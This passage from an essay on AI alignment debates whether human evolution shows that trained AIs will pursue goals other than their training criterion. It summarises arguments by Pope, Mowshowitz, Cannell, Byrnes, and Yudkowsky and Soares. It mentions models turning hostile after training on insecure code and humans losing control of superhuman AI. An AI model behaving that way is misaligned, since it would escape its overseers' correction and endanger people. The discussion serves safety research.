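Large language models fit the older analogy better than one might expect from this forecast. Engineers choose the training method, but gradient descent produces the network's inner workings, which are very hard to understand. The finished network can then answer questions while its weights stay fixed. Byrnes discussed GPT-3, an early large language model, and doubted that such a model would be enough by itself for human-level intelligence. He had no idea which route would be safer, and expected very difficult inner alignment problems on both.

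### Culture and fresh training runs

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) addresses a more specific prediction, Nate Soares's warning of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. Soares thought human history showed the same pattern.

Pope attributes the human jump in ability to culture. Other animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die, but humans pass on some of what they learn. He supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection updates the genes once. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives in culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. He argues that AI developers have no comparable untapped source of learning, because they already put most of their computing power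 into training one large model. They could reproduce evolution's arrangement only by giving an inner learning process billions of times more effort than the outer one and leaving it unsupervised, which he considers obviously dangerous.

The essay also argues that each person is a fresh training run, with new experiences and rewards. It therefore rejects the common description of the fitness example, in which evolution trained humans in one environment and their behaviour then failed in another. A child today who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it and finding it rewarding, not by misapplying a lesson from the savannah. Pope concludes that the gap between human values and fitness provides no evidence that AIs will be misaligned, although eight months earlier he had given evolution a weight of 4 per cent.

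The essay won first prize in a competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The win prompted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to publish *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to maximise their fitness. He argues that anyone who saw such a world would surely become less worried about AI, so the world we actually see must be some evidence for being more worried.

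In a long reply to Mowshowitz, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probability. Let $F$ be the claim that some general feature of training causes sharp left turns, and $H$ the fact that humans went through one. By Bayes's rule,

$$\frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(\neg F \mid H)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)} \times \frac{P(H \mid F)}{P(H \mid \neg F)}$$

Soares's argument works only if the jump ($H$) would have been unlikely without a general tendency ($F$). Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because culture would have produced it without one.

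Both men can be partly right. Mowshowitz is right that the human case counts as evidence, but that evidence could be too weak to matter. Suppose someone gives $F$ a probability of 50 per cent, and thinks that $H$ is certain if $F$ is true and 95 per cent likely if $F$ is false. Observing $H$ raises the probability of $F$ to only about 51 per cent, though observing that $H$ was false would have ruled $F$ out. Similarly, if early humans could not even think about fitness, they were almost certain not to value it, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about minds that can think about what their trainers want.

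Mowshowitz was also not reassured by the idea of fresh training runs. He argued that if a person's values depend on the details of their training, an AI's values will depend on the details of its own, and developers keep changing their data and methods as they build more capable systems. Pope found this baffling, since he could not see where else a system's values would come from. He is right that they come from training, but that doesn't settle how sensitive they are to its details. Some models turned hostile after learning to write insecure code, which suggests that the sensitivity can be considerable.

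### The only case, or one of billions

Yudkowsky had predicted some of these objections in *AGI Ruin*. He expected readers to point to differences between gradient descent and natural selection, such as the limited information that passes through the genome. He thought such readers were dismissing the only observed case of an outer process producing a general intelligence. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, likewise grants that the two processes differ but denies that the differences affect the lesson.

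The learning view challenges the claim that there is only one example of training that produces general intelligence. If Byrnes is right that the cortex starts out useless, every childhood is an example. Turner made much the same objection to Yudkowsky. A defender of the evolutionary example could reply that evolution had already designed the learning algorithm, so childhood only completes the process. But AI developers also design the learning algorithm before they train the network, which makes childhood the closer comparison to training.

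Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless used the fitness example again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists critiques of the book by Carlsmith, by Will MacAskill, and by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It also lists the older essays by Byrnes and Pope as critiques of Yudkowsky and Soares.

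*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* responds to the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", which uses the fitness example. The essay compares training to dog breeding, because breeders, like AI developers, choose the environment and which behaviour to reward. Dogs have less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, respond strongly to human faces and rarely attack people unprovoked. This is encouraging, but the essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might replace humans with more devoted owners.

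Breeding is also a better comparison than childhood in one respect, because developers can decide what to reward in an AI, whereas parents cannot choose a child's innate rewards, and the human brain sometimes rewards cruelty or cheating. The essay also acknowledges that people do not usually undergo the sudden, broad changes of character seen in some models after a little extra training. Human learning is therefore an imperfect guide too, which supports Pope's later decision to give more weight to experiments on AI.

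### Whether evolution failed

Another objection is that evolution has no goals, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out. Proponents of the argument can avoid this problem by treating fitness as the criterion of a training process, without assuming that anyone wanted it. But people then have to decide how to measure success by that criterion, and Cannell thinks humans have succeeded spectacularly.

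In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell measures success roughly by how many copies of human genes exist. By his estimate, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical species of great ape. If intelligence regularly broke the link between behaviour and reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier clever species that died out because they stopped having children, but nobody has found any. He thinks it is a mistake to complain that people do not consciously pursue fitness, because the methods evolution used instead have worked so well.

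A commenter objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to population size. For example, a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than other members of the species will spread, even if each copy slightly reduces everybody's offspring and the species eventually goes extinct. Cannell replied that selection also operates between groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. The example shows that selection within a species does not maximise population size. It does not refute Cannell's weaker claim, because people can ignore fitness as a goal and still leave a great many descendants.

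Humans' evolutionary success may not last, however. Byrnes notes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), his review of the dispute, that most countries now have birth rates well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to replace the population. People still have some children, and their descendants might settle other planets. Byrnes thinks nobody can say whether this counts as success without deciding, for example, whether uploaded minds with no DNA would count as descendants.

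Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. Ev designed their learning algorithm and innate drives, tested them in Africa, and then left them alone. When she returns in 2025, she finds people devoted to astrology and video games, taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them, and using birth control. Much of this would surprise her, even though she designed all their innate drives. Byrnes expects programmers to be surprised by their AIs in the same way, especially if those AIs can invent new technology and so keep changing the choices open to them.

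This version of the comparison accepts that people learn their values and still gives a reason to worry. Pope had already objected to putting programmers in evolution's place, because the causes behind their decisions are so different. That objection is weaker against Ev, who makes deliberate choices as an engineer would. The more serious difference, which Byrnes acknowledges, is that Ev never checked on her creations, while developers can supervise and correct an AI. Supervisors might also find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to achieve it. Byrnes cannot make a devastating plague, for instance, but he knows he opposes one. He remains mostly pessimistic because he doubts that a motive to obey would survive repeated changes in how an AI understands the world.

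### People and their own rewards

In his August 2022 essay, Pope again concedes that people are misaligned with their own reward circuitry as well as with fitness. Most people would refuse to press a button that would stimulate their reward circuits as strongly as possible but also kill a member of their family. Yudkowsky's narrower conclusion, that a mind need not pursue the criterion it was trained on, therefore also holds for human learning, which provides billions of examples.

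However, human learning also suggests a closer connection between training and values. Pope gives the example of people who know dogs and want the future to contain them. Developers need a set of rewards and experiences that leads to values people can accept, and nobody yet knows how to choose one reliably. The AI does not need to value the reward itself, and Turner points out that an AI that cared mainly about its reward would not care about humans.

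Pope expects the connection to be fairly robust even if the person becomes much more powerful. He thinks a dog-lover with great influence over the future would be very unlikely to eliminate dogs, although he admits that many people would harm themselves by recklessly altering their own minds. This seems plausible for dogs, but if value is fragile, an AI could keep most of what its training taught it to care about and still lose something essential. Ordinary human lives also offer little evidence of what happens when a mind has that much power.
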